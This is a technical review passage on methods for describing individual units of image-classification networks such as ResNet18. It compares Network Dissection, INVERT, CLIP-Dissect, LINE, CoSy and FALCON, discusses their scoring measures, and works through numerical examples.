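Both methods examine only the top 0.5% of a unit's responses, but weaker responses also contribute to the averages that the classifier receives. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) clustered each unit's positive responses into five ranges and searched for a separate formula of up to three concepts for each range.

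Weaker responses also affect predictions. In the network trained on Places365, removing the responses in any one of the five ranges changed 9.7% to 13.8% of predictions, and removing the top 0.5% of responses changed 12.9%.

La Rosa and colleagues also applied all three methods to 50 randomly chosen units of the ImageNet ResNet18. Besides IoU, they measured explanation coverage and activation coverage. Explanation coverage is the share of images with at least one active pixel in the region the formula describes, out of all images where the unit is active in the given range. Activation coverage is the share of active pixels in that region.

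| Method and range | IoU | Explanation coverage | Activation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection, top 0.5% | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Compositional, top 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Clustered, mean of five ranges | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Range 1 (weakest responses) | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Range 3 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Range 4 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
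| Range 5 (strongest responses) | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Most of the clustered method's large average gain comes from the weakest responses, whose formulas may reveal little about the unit. In the Places365 network, the formulas for the weakest range were mostly combinations such as "black OR blue OR grey", which apply to almost every image. An untrained network produced the same kind of formula in every range. Such broad formulas can reach a high IoU by chance. If a formula covers half of all pixels and an unrelated range of responses covers a third, they share about a sixth of the pixels, which gives an IoU of 0.25. La Rosa and colleagues call responses with such formulas unspecialised. In the Places365 network, they made up 93% of the weakest ranges and 37% of the second weakest, but almost none of the other three.

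For the strongest responses, the clustered method does only slightly better than the other two. An explanation coverage of 0.13 means that in 87% of the images where a unit is strongly active, no active pixel lies in the region its formula describes. This is probably because many units respond to more things than three concepts can cover, or to things that are not on the list of concepts. The coarse 7 by 7 grid is unlikely to be the main reason, because enlarging it produces large active regions that are more likely to touch the right object, and a single shared pixel is enough to count.

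The concept list is a serious limitation for this network. La Rosa and colleagues' standard set-up takes its concepts from ADE20k, a set of annotated scenes, but the ImageNet ResNet18 learned to separate 118 breeds of dog. A unit that responds only to the wiry muzzles of terriers would have a low IoU with every concept in a list of rooms, furniture and buildings. The choice of annotated images also affects the measures. For the Places365 network, the explanation coverage of Network Dissection was 0.14 with ADE20k and 0.32 with Pascal, another data set, while the mean IoU was 0.05 with both.

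### INVERT

Outlining objects takes a lot of work, and the penultimate layer has no spatial map to compare with the outlines. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which requires only labels for whether each image contains a concept. It scores a unit by the AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept produces a higher response than a random image without it. Suppose two photographs of dogs produce responses of 3 and 2, and three photographs without dogs produce 2.5, 1 and 0. The dog photograph produces the higher response in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A unit unrelated to dogs would have an AUC of about 0.5.

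INVERT also uses beam search to find formulas that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For the ImageNet ResNet18, Bykov and colleagues used the 50,000 validation photographs. Their concepts were the 1,000 ImageNet classes and 473 broader WordNet categories, such as "truck". This list includes specific kinds of animals and vehicles, which a list of scenes lacks, but no colours, textures or object parts.

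INVERT was tested on the network's 1,000 outputs, whose meaning is known because training tied each one to a class. It found the right class for 73.2% of them, compared with 19.2% for Network Dissection. The test probably favours INVERT, because the outputs have no position in the image and Network Dissection had to use masks made from rectangular boxes around the objects.

The features of the penultimate layer have no known answer. The results for unit 88 show how much the label depends on how broad it has to be:

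| Formula for unit 88 | Share of photographs covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.960 |
| recreational vehicle OR truck, but NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.923 |
| public transport OR motor vehicle, but NOT car | 1.6% | 0.823 |

Bykov and colleagues found the same pattern in 50 random units of this network and in three other networks. When a concept could be as rare as one class, units usually had their highest AUC for a single class. Requiring concepts to cover more photographs lowered the AUC, and longer formulas recovered part of the loss. Bykov and colleagues call the pattern a trade-off between simplicity and precision, but the length of the formula does not lower the AUC, since all three formulas for unit 88 have three concepts.

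The Mann–Whitney U test measures the significance of an AUC by giving the probability of a result at least as extreme if the unit's responses had nothing to do with the concept. All the INVERT labels shown in the paper pass at the 5% level. With so many photographs, though, even a weak association can pass. For a class with 50 photographs among 50,000, an AUC of about 0.58 is enough. The test also doesn't correct for the search over many concepts. About 74 of the 1,473 single concepts would pass at this level for a unit that responded at random. Chance still can't plausibly explain the best AUC for unit 88, which is more than 19 standard errors above 0.5.

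A unit with a very high AUC for a concept may still not respond mainly to that concept. The first formula for unit 88 covers 150 photographs and has an AUC of 0.96. This means that, on average, 4% of the other 49,850 photographs, or about 2,000, produce a stronger response than a photograph the formula covers. Most of the photographs with strong responses could therefore show something else.

INVERT can mislabel a unit if no one has thought to add the right concept to its dataset. It first labelled unit 154 of the same layer "African chameleon". Earlier work had found that networks trained on ImageNet respond to Chinese watermarks, so Bykov and colleagues added 50 photographs overlaid with random Chinese text and 50 with Latin text. The unit's label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. Unit 154 has one of the three largest weights for the class "carton", as does unit 296, which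 INVERT labels "box". ImageNet has no label for writing, so the network learned this feature without a label for it, presumably because it helped to predict a class.

### How reliable the scores are

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 scores, including IoU and AUC, using two simple tests. The missing labels test removes the concept label from a random half of the images that have it, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test makes the concept too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five passed: IoU, the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. AUC failed, and "inverse AUC", the variant they list for INVERT, is not among the five either.

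Both kinds of error can arise with six photographs, if a unit is active on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The right label is "pet". The share of active photographs that show the concept is 1 for "pet", but also for "animal", which is too broad. The share of the concept's photographs on which the unit is active is 1 for "pet", but also for "dog", which is too narrow. IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal", so it is the only one of the three measures that separates "pet" from both other labels.

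The weakness of AUC is greatest for rare concepts, such as ImageNet's individual dog breeds. Suppose a unit responds equally to all breeds of dog, and more strongly to dogs than to anything else. The 118 breeds have 5,900 validation photographs, and the label "dog" has an AUC of 1. A photograph of a Norfolk terrier ranks above all 44,100 photographs without a dog and above about half of the 5,850 photographs of other breeds. The label "Norfolk terrier" therefore has an AUC of 0.94, although it applies to fewer than 1% of the dogs to which the unit responds. Its IoU, calculated on whole photographs, would be 50 / 5,900, or less than 0.01.

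A label that is too broad lowers the AUC much more than one that is too narrow. If the label covered all the dogs and an equal number of random other photographs, the AUC would fall to 0.75. INVERT is therefore more likely to choose a label that is too narrow, which may be why so many units had their highest AUC for a single class. Researchers can counteract this by setting a minimum number of photographs, as Bykov and colleagues did for unit 88, but they have to choose the minimum themselves.

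IoU passes both tests, but Oikarinen and colleagues intend them as a necessary but not sufficient condition. The tests change only the labels, so they do not measure how the activation threshold and the coarse grid affect the score. A later stage of ResNet18 can have a higher IoU despite its coarser grid. In a ResNet18 trained on Places365, Bykov and colleagues found a mean IoU for single concepts of 0.058 in stage 4 and only 0.012 in stage 3, which has a finer 14 by 14 grid. The concepts on the list probably match the last stage's features better, by enough to outweigh the loss of resolution.

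In the same network, choosing labels by AUC often gave different results from choosing them by IoU. For single concepts in stage 4, the labels with the highest AUC had a mean AUC of 0.90 but a mean IoU of 0.006. The labels with the highest IoU had a mean AUC of 0.84. With formulas of three concepts, the mean AUC reached 0.998 while the mean IoU stayed below 0.003, which suggests that many of these formulas fit only a few images.

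IoU gave one unit in stage 3 the label "car", while AUC gave it "ocean". Its IoU for "ocean" was zero, yet ocean scenes were among the images with the highest average response. This can happen if the sea produces a moderate response across the whole map that never exceeds the threshold. Network Dissection does not count such a response, but if a unit in the last stage responded this way, averaging would pass the response on to the classifier.

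## Describing units in words and testing the descriptions

Network Dissection and INVERT can only describe a unit with labels that people have already attached to images. MILAN, CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect and LINE use models that connect images and language, so their descriptions can include words that appear in no labelled data set. Such descriptions are harder to check because there may be no labelled photographs to test them on, as with "circular motion". The CoSy test instead generates pictures from the description.

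### Captions and word lists

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced MILAN in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). They asked people to describe the image regions to which units respond most strongly, and trained two models on the answers. The first estimates p(s|M), the probability that a person would describe a set of regions M with the words s. The second estimates p(s), the probability that a person would use those words for any unit at all. For a new unit, MILAN takes the regions from its 15 top-activating images and looks for the description with the highest value of

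log p(s|M) − λ log p(s),

where λ is a constant. The second term penalises descriptions that would suit almost any unit. Suppose "animal" has a probability of 0.2 for the unit's regions and 0.1 in general, while "owl" has 0.1 and 0.005. With λ = 0, MILAN would choose "animal". With λ = 1, "animal" scores log 2 ≈ 0.7 and "owl" scores log 20 ≈ 3.0, so it would choose "owl".

CLIP-Dissect describes units without needing human descriptions. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts to give matching pairs similar vectors. CLIP converts every photograph in a collection and every word on a list into a vector, and the inner product of a photograph's vector and a word's vector measures how well the word fits the photograph. The method works with any word list, and Oikarinen and Weng normally use the 20,000 most common English words.

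For each unit, CLIP-Dissect takes the 100 photographs with the highest average response. A softmax over the word list turns the inner products for a photograph x into p(t|x), the probability of the word t. Each photograph also has a probability q(x) of being a true example of what the unit detects, which falls evenly from 0.998 for the strongest response to 0.97 for the hundredth. The score of a word is

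Σ_x log(1 + q(x)·(p(t|x) − 1)) − log p(t),

where p(t) measures how well the word fits the top photographs of all the units in the layer, on average. If q(x) were 1, a single photograph that did not fit at all would rule the word out, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. With q(x) = 0.97, such a photograph subtracts only 3.5. Oikarinen and Weng examined 500 random units and found that the chosen word was a good match for 65.5% of them.

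CLIP-Dissect can name things that its photographs don't show. Oikarinen and Weng ran it on the outputs of an ImageNet ResNet-50 with photographs from CIFAR100, which contains no dogs, and it found the right breed for 46 of the 118 breed outputs. The photographs that strongly activate a terrier output presumably resemble terriers in some way that CLIP's vectors also reflect. This makes the method flexible, but a unit's name doesn't prove that the unit ever responded to the thing named.

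### Checking candidates with generated pictures

Bai, Iyer and colleagues introduced Describe-and-Dissect in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024). The method adds crops of the important regions to its collection of images so that it can consider small details separately. A captioning model describes the images that activate the unit most, and GPT, a language model, condenses the captions into a few candidate descriptions. An image generator then generates images from each candidate, and the method keeps the description whose images activate the unit most.

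Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, turned this single check into a loop. LINE requires only the unit's responses and no access to the network's weights. It works as follows:

1. **Start.** LINE runs 50 validation photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes through the network and ranks the class names by the unit's average response. The five best names and five random ones form a scoreboard, after LINE has scored them again on generated pictures.
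2. **Propose.** Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, reads the scoreboard and suggests a new concept of one to three words that relates to the best ones so far.
3. **Generate.** Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an image generator, draws five realistic photos of the concept with random camera angles and lighting.
4. **Measure.** The network processes the five pictures, and LINE records the unit's responses.
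5. **Score.** The mean of the five responses becomes the concept's score and goes on the scoreboard.
6. **Refine.** LINE repeats steps 2 to 5, normally ten times in all.
7. **Summarise.** The language model names what the three best concepts have in common, and LINE scores this summary in the same way. The concept with the highest score on the whole board becomes the description.

Zaigrajew and colleagues show a full run for unit 1255 of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365:

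| Step | Concept | Mean response |
|---|---|---|
| Start | pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | barbell | 0.62 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

In its third round, the loop found "weightlifting", which is not an ImageNet class. All seven later proposals concerned bars, weights or iron, and none returned to pool tables, so this run would not have shown whether the unit also responds to billiards for some separate reason. The low score of "weighted axis" is weak evidence about the unit because the image generator drew such an abstract idea poorly.

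LINE took almost nine minutes per unit on the ImageNet ResNet18, so labelling all 512 units in the penultimate layer would take about three days. CLIP-Dissect labelled every unit in five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, though on different hardware.

### The CoSy test

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests a unit's description using generated pictures. SDXL generates 50 pictures from the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of", followed by the description. The network then processes these pictures and a control set, which for ImageNet networks is the validation photographs, and CoSy compares the unit's responses to the two sets. If the description is good, the generated pictures should activate the unit more than the controls do.

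CoSy reports two numbers. One is the AUC, as in INVERT, but with generated images in place of labelled photographs of the concept. The other is the mean activation difference, or MAD:

MAD = (mean response to generated images − mean response to controls) / (standard deviation of the responses to controls).

Suppose four control images produce responses of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and two generated images produce 1.5 and 3. The AUC measures how reliably the generated images excite the unit. It is 0.88 here because the generated image has the higher response in seven of the eight pairs. The MAD measures how strongly they excite it. The control responses have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.82, and the generated images' responses have a mean of 2.25, so the MAD is 1.25/0.82 ≈ 1.5. If the second generated image produced 30 instead of 3, the MAD would rise to 18 but the AUC would stay the same.

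Kopf and colleagues checked the test on 50 output units of the ImageNet ResNet18, whose correct names are the class names. The correct names had a mean AUC of 0.98 and a MAD of 6.46. Randomly chosen class names had a mean AUC of 0.47 and a MAD of −0.11, both close to chance. The output units responded similarly to generated pictures and real photographs of their class, with slightly higher values for the generated pictures.

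The AUC of the random names had a standard deviation of 0.21. If the scores were normally distributed, about one random name in 17 would reach 0.8, so a score of that size for a single unit is weak evidence. The check also compares correct names only with random ones, so it does not establish that CoSy can separate "great grey owl" from "bird of prey". Oikarinen and colleagues ran tests that make a label too narrow or too broad. They found that both MAD and AUC fail these tests, and they advise against relying on either alone.

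### Scores for the penultimate layer

Kopf and colleagues and Zaigrajew and colleagues both applied CoSy to random units in the penultimate layer of the ImageNet ResNet18.

| Method | AUC, Kopf (50 units) | MAD, Kopf | AUC, Zaigrajew (100 units) | MAD, Zaigrajew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.61 | 0.69 | not tested | not tested |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.93 | 3.85 | 0.90 | 3.42 |
| INVERT | 0.93 | 3.23 | 0.85 | 2.16 |
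| Describe-and-Dissect | not tested | not tested | 0.77 | 1.97 |
| LINE | not tested | not tested | 0.97 | 4.76 |

MILAN's descriptions did little better than random names. Many were too vague for an image generator to use well, such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or even "nothing". Some of MILAN's low score may therefore come from the test, since CoSy would have no good way to confirm that a unit responds to white areas even if it does.

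Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute Describe-and-Dissect's low score to cropping. They think a crop without its surroundings often shows nothing recognisable, so the captioning model produces broad phrases such as "various perched creatures".

INVERT's AUC dropped from 0.93 to 0.85 between the two studies. The change in vocabulary is a more likely cause than the choice of units, which probably doesn't explain a drop of almost four times its standard error. Kopf and colleagues had added the class names of ImageNet and Places365 to the default vocabularies of INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, and Zaigrajew and colleagues removed them. They write that this left INVERT with the 1,000 ImageNet class names, but the labels they print for this network include "bird of prey", "white goods" and "bear", which are broader WordNet categories. INVERT's labels in the second study therefore seem to have come mainly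 from broad categories, and a label that is too broad lowers the AUC. CLIP-Dissect still had its 20,000 English words, and its smaller drop could be due to chance.

Each study may also favour one of the methods it compares. INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, which is one of CoSy's two measures. LINE chooses its labels by a unit's response to pictures from SDXL, the image generator that CoSy also uses. When Zaigrajew and colleagues had LINE use FLUX instead, LINE's AUC on this network fell to 0.95, which is still the highest in the comparison.

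### Lower layers

Kopf and colleagues also tested 50 units in each of the four stages of the ImageNet ResNet18. Every method scored lower in earlier stages, and the decline was clearer in MAD than in AUC. MILAN and FALCON, which matches crops to captions with CLIP, both stayed near an AUC of 0.5. In stage 2, synthetic images made to activate the units showed simple patterns, but the methods mostly gave the units elaborate descriptions.

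In tests by Zaigrajew and colleagues, LINE was the only method whose average AUC stayed above 0.8 in every layer they examined, across five networks. This is surprising because LINE starts from names of animals and objects. A unit in an early stage might respond to a certain green, for example. Pictures of any reliably green object would then give a high AUC, even though the object's name would not describe what the unit detects.

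### Names that sound like classes

LINE's examples for the ImageNet ResNet18 include twelve units from the averaged maps of stage 4, which are the penultimate features. Three of these units show how the methods agree and differ. The numbers after LINE's concepts are mean responses, and the numbers in brackets are CoSy AUCs.

| Unit | Concepts on LINE's scoreboard | LINE's label | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
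|---|---|---|---|---|
| 433 | airliner 5.93, airplane 5.40 | airliner (1.00) | aircraft (0.99) | car (0.94) |
| 417 | great grey owl 4.79, bald eagle 4.29, bird of prey 3.13 | great grey owl (0.99) | butterfly (0.79) | bird of prey (0.99) |
| 176 | tank 4.21, revolver 2.94, firearm 1.98 | tank (1.00) | furnished (0.97) | bear (0.96) |

Unit 433 clearly responds to aircraft. For unit 176, the three methods produced unrelated names, all with an AUC of at least 0.96. The unit may be polysemantic, or tanks, bears and furnished rooms may share some visual property that none of the names describe. Either way, an AUC close to 1 does not establish which description is right.

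Eleven of LINE's twelve labels are names of ImageNet classes, including "potter's wheel", "oscilloscope" and "barber chair". The exception is "bathroom fixture". LINE's procedure would favour class names even if the units responded to something broader, so these labels are not strong evidence that single units in the penultimate layer each represent one class.

One reason is that the score tends to favor narrower concepts. The mean response to pictures of a broad concept is an average over its kinds, so it can't exceed the mean response to the kind the unit responds to most. If a unit responds to all birds of prey but slightly more to owls, "owl" will score higher than "bird of prey", and "great grey owl" may score higher than both. Unit 417 fits this pattern, since "bird of prey" scores lower than either bird. The same effect works against the summary step, which looks for a broader concept.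 In a longer run with 20 rounds on two networks, the summary supplied only about 4% of the final labels.

The other reason is that the starting list consists of class names. A ResNet18 trained on the scene labels of Places365 offers a rough control, because LINE started from the same list for its units. Seven of the twelve labels shown for that network are also ImageNet class names, such as "studio couch", "cauliflower" and "American coot", although the network was not trained to recognise these classes. When Zaigrajew and colleagues tested the best name from the starting scoreboard without refinement, its mean AUC was 0.92 for the ImageNet ResNet18 and 0.87 for the Places365 ResNet18. The names of 1,000 varied things can therefore describe many units fairly well in a network that was not trained on those classes, and training on them seems to raise the score only a little.

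The loop finds better names outside the list. The language model supplied the final label for an average of 25% of units across all the networks, with a maximum of 44%. When the starting list was cut to a tenth of its size, the share rose to as much as 58%, while the AUC for the ImageNet ResNet18 fell only from 0.97 to 0.94. Not every new label is a new concept, though. For one unit of the Places365 ResNet18, LINE counted "barber's chair" as its own discovery, with a response of 2.16, compared with 2.12 for the class name "barber chair".

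Results from CLIP-Dissect don't depend on a list of classes, but they come mainly from the ImageNet ResNet-50. Oikarinen and Weng named the units in its penultimate layer with common English words and compared each name with the class names. A unit's name tended to be closer in meaning to a class if the unit had a large weight for that class, but the correlation between weight and similarity was only 0.12 over all two million weights and 0.26 over the 50,000 largest. In one example, the three units with the largest weights for a class each seemed to detect that class already. Some units in that network therefore closely resemble a class, but most weights connect units and classes with little in common.

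If the word list has no class names, a description can also fail to show that a unit resembles a class. Each output unit of the ResNet-50 stands for a class by construction. CLIP-Dissect gave 95% of these units exactly the right name when its word list was the class names. When the list was 20,000 common words instead, the average similarity in meaning between its names and the right ones was 0.53, on a scale where identical meanings score 1. Unit 433's description may be "aircraft" rather than the more specific "airliner" only because "airliner" is a rare word.

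The ImageNet ResNet18 has 512 penultimate units for 1,000 classes, so there aren't enough units for every class to have its own. The evidence is consistent with units that respond most strongly to one or a few classes and less strongly to many other things, related or not. LINE's labels describe only what a unit responds to most strongly.

### Removing the named object from a photograph

A picture of an airliner usually contains sky and a runway, so a unit that responded to either would also score well on "airliner". To separate an object from its surroundings, Zaigrajew and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated a unit and used an image-editing model to remove only the object named in LINE's description of that unit. They did this for units in the penultimate layer of the ResNet-50 trained on Places365, not for a ResNet18.

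Removing a volcano or a steam train lowered the response of the matching unit almost to zero, and removing a barometer lowered it partly, so the response in these photographs depended on the named object. Some other edits failed because the model left part of the object in place, changed something unrelated, or returned a picture of a different size, which could lower the response by itself. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the edited pictures by hand. The removal test also covers only photographs with strong responses, so it cannot show what else the unit responds to.

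### How much of a unit's behaviour a label predicts

LINE's labels, like INVERT's, leave many strong responses unexplained. At an AUC of 0.97, on average about 1,500 of the 50,000 control photographs activate the unit at least as strongly as a generated picture does, and each class has only 50 photographs in that set.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured how well a label predicts a unit's responses across all the validation photographs. They used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to score how well the label fits each photograph, then correlated the scores with the unit's responses. For the ImageNet ResNet18, the mean correlation was 0.057 for LINE, 0.047 for INVERT, 0.044 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.041 for CLIP-Dissect. The paper reports these values multiplied by ten, which is why some of its entries exceed 1. A correlation of 0.057 explains about 0.3% of the variance in a unit's responses.

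Much of this follows from how rare the named things are. If a label applies to a share p of the photographs, and the unit's mean response to them is d standard deviations above its overall mean, a perfect yes-or-no judgement of the label has a correlation with the responses of

r = d·√(p/(1 − p)).

A label for a single class covers a fraction p = 0.001 of the photographs. With d = 4.76, the MAD that LINE reached, r is only 0.15. A label such as "dog" would cover the 118 breeds and about 12% of the photographs. Even if these raised the response by one standard deviation, r would be 0.37. CoSy's MAD is much higher for the single-class label, while the correlation is higher for "dog", so the two measures give high scores to different kinds of description.

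LINE's measured correlation of 0.057 is still well below 0.15. SigLIP's errors and labels that fit the generated pictures better than real photographs could each explain part of the gap. The refinement loop doesn't seem to improve the correlation. The best name from the starting scoreboard had a correlation of 0.063, slightly higher than LINE's final labels, although its AUC was lower. Joining the three best concepts on the scoreboard with "and" raised the correlation to 0.097. Zaigrajew and colleagues did not make this their standard method because the combined descriptions can be complicated or consist of synonyms.

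### Explaining the full range of responses

A label that describes only a unit's strongest responses would be enough if the unit's other responses hardly mattered to the network. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on an ImageNet ResNet-50. They set one unit at a time to zero, recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each validation photograph, and calculated what share of the total change came from the photographs to which the unit responded most strongly.

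| Photographs included, by strength of response | Share of the effect, stage 4 | Share of the effect, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images, as in MILAN) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images, as in CLIP-Dissect) | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

In stage 4, each of a unit's top 100 photographs contributes about ten times as much to the unit's effect as an average photograph. But the top 100 are so few that the other photographs account for 98% of the effect. The ImageNet ResNet18 has a quarter as many units in its last stage as this network, so its figures could differ, but MILAN and CLIP-Dissect base their labels for that stage on equally few photographs.

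To cover the whole range of a unit's responses, Oikarinen and Weng describe the unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as w_1 × "dog" + w_2 × "pet". They first estimate the probability that each concept appears in each photograph, using either existing labels or SigLIP. They then fit a regression on 70% of the photographs to predict the unit's response from these probabilities, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. Starting from the concepts with the largest weights, they add one concept at a time and stop after ten, or sooner if another concept barely improves the prediction. They test the result on a separate 20% of the photographs.

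Oikarinen and Weng also replaced a unit's real responses with predicted ones and scored the effect on the network. Their sums of concepts scored more than three times as high as existing descriptions. The sums also show that a unit can respond to different things at different strengths. Unit 140 in the last stage of the ResNet-50 responds to different kinds of birds at different strengths. The sum for unit 136 begins with 2.78 × "snowmobile" + 2.60 × "ski" + 1.97 × "sled", and the unit responds most strongly to these snow scenes. It responds more weakly to dogs and similar animals, which a label based on the images with the strongest responses would miss.

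## Groups of units, directions and learned dictionaries

A unit that responds to snowmobiles and, more weakly, to dogs is hard to describe on its own. If a second unit responds to dogs but not to snowmobiles, their combined responses can be used to distinguish the two, so a group of units may have a clearer meaning than any of its members. Kalibhat and colleagues studied such groups with FALCON, a method for describing units in words. Other researchers look for meaningful directions in feature space instead.

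### FALCON and its contrasting images

FALCON runs the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs through a network and scales each feature vector to length 1. For a given unit, it takes the photographs whose response exceeds a threshold α and crops them to the regions that drive the response most. CLIP then finds the five captions that fit each crop best in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. FALCON gives each word w in these captions the score

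score(w) = (1/n) Σ_q max_p C_qp,

where n is the number of crops. C_qp is CLIP's similarity between crop q and caption p if the caption contains w, and 0 otherwise. If "shaggy" appears in captions for two of three crops, with best similarities of 0.33 and 0.30, its score is 0.21.

A high-scoring word may describe something that the top photographs share but that the unit doesn't respond to. FALCON therefore looks for contrasting photographs, which resemble the top ones in their other features but produce a below-average response in the unit. It discards every word that also describes the contrasting photographs. For the komondor unit of the ResNet18 trained with SimCLR, the best words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). FALCON discarded "white" and "dog" because they also described the contrasting photographs, and kept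 the other four.

FALCON keeps only the words that distinguish a unit's top photographs from similar ones, so it can discard a word for something the unit requires. For example, the komondor unit may respond only to pictures that contain a dog, but FALCON discards "dog" because other dogs don't activate the unit.

Kalibhat and colleagues asked crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the relevance of 600 words, with three workers per word. The workers found 94.6% of the top-ranked words relevant, and 84.2% of all the words when FALCON supplied six per unit. Their choices overlapped by 79% on average. In a separate comparison on 115 units, workers preferred FALCON's words in 86.4% of cases, MILAN's description in 13.5% and Network Dissection's label in 0.1%.

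The workers saw the same crops that FALCON had used, so they judged whether the words fit those crops, not whether the unit responds to new pictures of the same thing. CoSy tested responses to new pictures on the ImageNet ResNet18, and FALCON's descriptions scored close to chance.

### How many units qualify on their own

Kalibhat and colleagues consider a unit for explanation only if its response exceeds α on more than ten photographs, where α is the mean of all responses in the layer plus 16 standard deviations. The table gives their results for the last features of ResNet-50 networks, one trained on class labels and the others on photographs alone. A group counts as interpretable if the photographs that activate it are similar enough, as measured by CLIP.

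| Training | Threshold α | Units that qualify | Interpretable groups | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 0.27 | 0.68% | 91 | 183 |
| SimCLR | 0.34 | 21.92% | 293 | 676 |
| MoCo | 0.34 | 17.70% | 271 | 559 |
| DINO | 0.14 | 16.66% | not given | not given |
| BYOL | 0.24 | 25.63% | 281 | 477 |
| SimSiam | 0.32 | 8.00% | 249 | 578 |
| SwAV | 0.31 | 6.00% | 182 | 417 |

According to the paper's abstract, less than 20% of features are individually explainable. SimCLR and BYOL exceed 20%, but some of the units that qualify have top photographs with nothing obvious in common, so the explainable share is smaller than the table's figures. In the network trained on labels, 0.68% of units qualify, or about 14 of 2,048.

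These figures do not necessarily contradict the high CoSy scores for the penultimate layer of the ImageNet ResNet18, where LINE's descriptions reached an average AUC of 0.97. The two results concern different networks, and FALCON's threshold selects units that dominate the whole feature vector on some photographs, which CoSy does not measure. The squares of the features in a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so a response of 0.27 accounts for 7.3% of the total, about 150 times an equal share among 2,048 units. A unit can respond to airliners far more than to anything else without ever dominating the vector.

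The same rule would probably be harder to meet in a ResNet18. It has 512 features instead of 2,048, so the average square is four times as large. If the responses were otherwise distributed as in the labelled ResNet-50, α would double to 0.54, and a unit would have to supply 29% of the sum of squares to qualify. At most three units could qualify on any one photograph. The very low figure for training on labels may therefore mean only that such networks spread each photograph's activity over many units.

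CoSy and FALCON also differ in how they treat a unit that responds to several things. CoSy can give high scores to several unrelated names for the same unit, as it did for unit 176 of the ImageNet ResNet18 (tank, bear and furnished). Under FALCON, a person who saw a mixture of tanks, bears and rooms in the unit's top photographs would call it unexplainable, which is compatible with the high CoSy scores.

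### Units that are clearer together

In the ResNet-50 trained with DINO, unit 1927 responds most strongly to rockets and morel mushrooms, and unit 763 to fly agaric mushrooms and corals. Photographs that strongly activate both units show only the texture of morels, while photographs that activate unit 763 together with unit 1007 show the patterns of coral reefs. The meaning of a strong response in unit 763 therefore depends on which other units are active.

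FALCON finds such groups automatically by listing the units above α for each photograph and collecting the photographs with exactly the same list. It keeps a list if more than ten photographs share it and their average CLIP similarity is high enough. Most groups contain one or two units, and the largest contain nine. Kalibhat and colleagues note that the threshold can be lower for groups than for single units, which would help explain how a network with about 14 qualifying units has 91 interpretable groups.

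Some of the gain in clarity is automatic, because fewer photographs meet two conditions than one, and the search then keeps only groups whose photographs are alike. A fairer comparison would raise the threshold for a single unit until it had as few photographs as the pair. If unit 763 still mixed fly agarics with corals at that threshold, the second unit would be adding information. The examples suggest that the second unit does add information, since the photographs for unit 763 show two different subjects depending on which unit it is paired with.

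Kalibhat and colleagues fitted a linear map between the features of two networks trained without labels, SimCLR and MoCo, and used its largest weights to find the MoCo units that correspond to each SimCLR unit. In six of their seven examples, one SimCLR unit corresponded to two or three MoCo units. SimCLR's komondor unit mapped to MoCo units 139 and 417, and a pineapple unit mapped to units 139 and 246. MoCo's unit 139 therefore contributes to two unrelated concepts that have separate units in SimCLR. This suggests that networks that represent much the same things can differ in which concepts have their own unit.

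### Finding directions without labels

A group of units acts like a logical AND, because all of its units have to be active. A direction with a threshold can do the same job, but it is more general because it can give the units unequal or negative weights. Several standard methods look for useful directions in a table of activations with one row per image and one column per unit:

- K-means clustering starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images and repeats. The line from the origin to a centre is a direction.
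- Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the table as a product of two smaller tables without negative entries. One contains the directions and the other the amount of each direction in each image. This suits features that follow a ReLU, because the parts can only add up and never cancel.
- Principal component analysis finds directions at right angles to one another that capture as much of the variation as possible. Concepts that overlap in the network can't each have their own component.

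K-means assigns an image to a single cluster, whereas the other two methods can represent an image of a husky in snow as some amount of dog plus some amount of snow.

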